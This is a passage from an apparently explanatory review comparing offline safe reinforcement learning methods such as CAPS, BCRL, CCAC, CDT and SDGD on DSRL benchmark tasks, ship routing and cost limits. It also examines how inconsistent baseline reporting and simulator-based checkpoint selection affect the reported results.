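| Method | Training runs for three limits | Safe tasks | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 3 | 31 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CAPS | 1 | 34 | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
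| CCAC | 1 | 22 | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| BCRL | 1 | 38 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

CAPS and BCRL do at least as well as BC-Safe with a third of the training runs. On the 31 tasks where BCRL and BC-Safe were both safe, BCRL earned more reward on 25 and less on four. On the 30 tasks where CAPS and BC-Safe were both safe, CAPS earned more on 21 and less on seven, though on eight of those 21 the difference was 0.03 or less.

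The adaptive methods show their largest gains in MetaDrive, where BC-Safe is very conservative. On the easy road with medium traffic, its reward was 0.04, compared with 0.73 for BCRL. On the SafetyGymnasium tasks, the adaptive methods are only slightly ahead.

CCAC and CDT, however, are safe on far fewer tasks than BC-Safe, which clones only the logged trajectories that meet the cost limit. BC-Safe would have been the safer choice for a user who knows the limit in advance and can train a policy for it.

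BC-Safe is also a fairly weak baseline by now. TraC and O3SRL have both outperformed it, but none of the three papers includes either. On DroneRun with κ = 5, the retrained O3SRL had an average cost of 0.68 times the limit, while CAPS's was 12.06 times the limit in the CAPS paper. One task is limited evidence, but it shows that beating BC-Safe doesn't guarantee matching the best method that trains for a known κ.

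### How much reward does safety cost?

The difference in reward between BCRL and CDT varies widely between tasks. On HalfCheetahVelocity it is small, with BCRL earning 0.93 and CDT 1.00, both within the cost limit. In MetaDrive, BCRL earned much more than CDT (0.69 against 0.42) at almost the same average cost.

Staying within the cost limit sacrifices an especially large share of the reward on the Button tasks. In Brahmanage and Kumar's table, CDT earned a reward of 0.53 on PointButton1 at 1.68 times the limit, while BCRL earned 0.07 at 0.79 times the limit. On CarButton2, BCRL's reward was −0.20. The CAPS paper gives some rewards for that task in both raw and normalised form, and a normalised reward of zero corresponds to a raw reward of about zero, which is roughly what a robot would earn by standing still. BCRL therefore counts as safe on CarButton2 but earned less reward than a stationary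 robot would have.

One way to allow for this is to count only the tasks on which a method was safe and earned a reward of at least 0.1. This cut-off is arbitrary, and some tasks may have no safe policy that reaches it.

| Method | Safe, standard limits | Safe with reward ≥ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 21 | 20 |
| CAPS | 34 | 29 |
| CCAC | 22 | 10 |
| BCRL | 38 | 34 |

| Method | Safe, limit of 10 | Safe with reward ≥ 0.1 |
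|---|---|---|
| CDT | 16 | 14 |
| CAPS | 21 | 16 |
| CCAC | 20 | 7 |
| FISOR | 27 | 23 |
| SDGD | 36 | 28 |

The first table uses Brahmanage and Kumar's scores, and the second uses Chen and colleagues'. CCAC loses the most in both. On all nine driving tasks in both papers, its reward was negative and its cost was almost zero, so its cars were safe because they did not go anywhere.

SDGD leads overall but loses on eight tasks. On one of them, Walker2dVelocity, it earned a reward of 0.09 with a cost of 0.98 times the limit, while CAPS earned 0.80 with a cost near zero. SDGD's "36 of 38" count includes several policies that are too poor to be useful.

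Comparing one method's results at different limits also shows how much reward is lost when the limit tightens. According to the CAPS paper's appendix, CAPS's average reward over the 38 tasks fell from 0.44 at limits of 60 and 30 to 0.32 at limits of 10 and 5. At the tighter setting, CAPS still exceeded the limit on 20 tasks, and meeting it on those would probably have lowered its reward further.

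### The same method in different papers

These comparisons are only as reliable as the baseline results, and researchers usually run the baselines themselves. For CAPS, Brahmanage and Kumar's table agrees with the original paper. In both, CAPS is safe on 34 tasks and fails on the same four (CarCircle1, CarCircle2, SwimmerVelocity and DroneRun).

CDT's results are much less consistent across papers. On PointButton1, its cost is 1.68 times the limit in DSRL's table, whose figures Brahmanage and Kumar repeat, but 2.99 times the limit in the CAPS paper, even though the reward is 0.53 in both. On CarCircle2, its reward is 0.66 in DSRL and 0.65 in CAPS, but its cost is 2.53 times the limit in DSRL and 4.22 times in CAPS.

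The two papers report equal rewards but different costs, which suggests that the policies behaved alike and the papers averaged differently. In the CAPS paper, CDT's cost on PointButton1 was between 96 and 116 at limits from 10 to 60. A cost of about 100 gives an average score of about 3 over limits of 20, 40 and 80, but a score of only 1.25 at a limit of 80 alone. DSRL's figure would be easier to explain if it came mainly from the loosest limit. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the two papers nearly agree on PointGoal1 (1.12 and 1.03).

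On the medium road with dense traffic, the CDT policies themselves must have differed between DSRL's results and the CAPS paper. In DSRL's results, the cars drove well, earning a reward of 0.88, but their cost was 2.41 times the limit. In the CAPS paper, they hardly drove, earning 0.21 at a cost of 0.29 times the limit. Different target rewards could produce such a gap.

The CAPS and SDGD papers both publish results for the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks at κ = 10, so a difference in the limit can't explain why their results disagree. CDT was safe on five tasks in each paper, but only two of those tasks were the same. On PointButton1, CDT had a reward of 0.51 and a cost of 9.56 times the limit in the CAPS paper, but a reward of 0.06 and a cost of 1.53 times the limit in the SDGD paper. The results for CAPS agreed more closely, with seven safe tasks in one paper, ten in the other, and six in common.

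CCAC's results on CarRun differ even more. Its average cost was 0.68 times the limit in Brahmanage and Kumar's test, which used limits of 10, 20 and 40, but 18.13 times the limit in Chen and colleagues' test, which used a limit of 10. The different limits don't explain the gap, because a ratio of 18.13 at κ = 10 would by itself have raised Brahmanage and Kumar's three-limit average above 6. The two groups evidently trained very different CCAC policies.

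Small samples add to the uncertainty. All three papers use three seeds and 20 episodes for each seed and limit. BCRL's cost on PointButton1 was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. If we treat the 180 episodes as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.48 to 1.10, so we can't be confident that even the policy's average cost is within the limit. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 180 episodes come from only three trained policies.

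A difference of one or two safe tasks between methods therefore means very little. The gap between CAPS and CCAC under the standard limits is too large to come from this kind of noise alone, though the CarRun results leave some doubt about how well outside researchers have run CCAC.

### Choosing the policy with the simulator's help

Training produces a series of policies, and the last one isn't always the best. A researcher with a simulator can test policies periodically during training and publish the best one's score, but a farm with only a log of flights can't run those tests.

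Brahmanage and Kumar evaluate LSPC, a 2025 method from Koirala and colleagues that trains a policy to seek reward within a learned model of cautious behaviour. Koirala and colleagues trained for a million steps and tested the policy in the simulator every 20,000 steps, which gives 50 policies to choose from. When Brahmanage and Kumar used only the final policy, LSPC was safe on 20 of the 38 tasks. When they instead chose the best policy from each run, both LSPC and BCRL were safe in every environment they report.

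Such a large effect isn't surprising. Suppose only one in ten of a method's policies is safe. If the 50 policies were independent, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one was safe. The real chance would be lower, because successive policies from one run resemble one another. Reporting the same score that was used to choose the best policy also favours policies that were merely lucky in their test episodes.

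BCRL's main results avoid this problem but may contain a milder version of it, because they depend on the expectile level of the cost critic. Brahmanage and Kumar tried three levels on eight tasks:

| Level for cost | Four SafetyGymnasium tasks: safe | Four BulletSafetyGym tasks: safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 |

No single level was safe on all eight. The main results closely match a level of 0.3 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, the only combination in the table that is safe throughout. Brahmanage and Kumar don't claim to have chosen these levels without the simulator. The perfect score of 38 is therefore the result for a well-tuned BCRL, and a farm that trained it once with a reasonable guess at the settings should expect some failures.

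Brahmanage and Kumar use one budget rule for MetaDrive and a different one elsewhere. This choice matters less, because their method was safe on all 38 tasks with either rule.

### Real ships, and limits that move

DSRL's logs come from simulators, so evidence from real data is valuable. In the Singapore Strait test, Brahmanage and Kumar trained policies on about 100,000 ship journeys and evaluated them in the most congested fifth of the scenarios. BCRL's routes stayed closest to the captains', with an average displacement of 52 metres, compared with 87 for CAPS and 371 for CCAC.

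CCAC spent the least time near other ships, but its average speed was 21.4 metres per second, or about 42 knots, while the captains averaged under 9 knots. No tanker could follow that policy, so a low cost in a simulator can come from behaviour that is impossible in the real system.

The ship test has no results for different limits, so it doesn't show whether BCRL would keep a wider distance if a shipping company asked for one. Lin and colleagues' advertising trial of TREBI is more relevant to adaptation because every advertiser had its own budget and the platform was live, though TREBI still violated the constraints on about one trajectory in seven. Chen and colleagues leave real-world tests of SDGD to future work.

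The counts of safe tasks also give little evidence about thresholds outside the range of the logged data, because the standard thresholds fall inside it. The evidence outside that range comes from the separate tests described earlier, in which CCAC coped with the loss of its lowest-cost trajectories but SaFormer did not.

The counts also don't cover a limit that changes during an episode, because DSRL fixes κ before each episode begins. The separate tests of CCAC and SDGD only raised the limit, and lowering it would be more demanding. Suppose a drone has spent 15 seconds above the safe speed under a limit of 40 seconds, and the operator lowers the limit to 20. The drone can now spend only 5 more seconds above the safe speed instead of 25, so a policy that would have flown fast in the second half of the episode has to change its behavior immediately.
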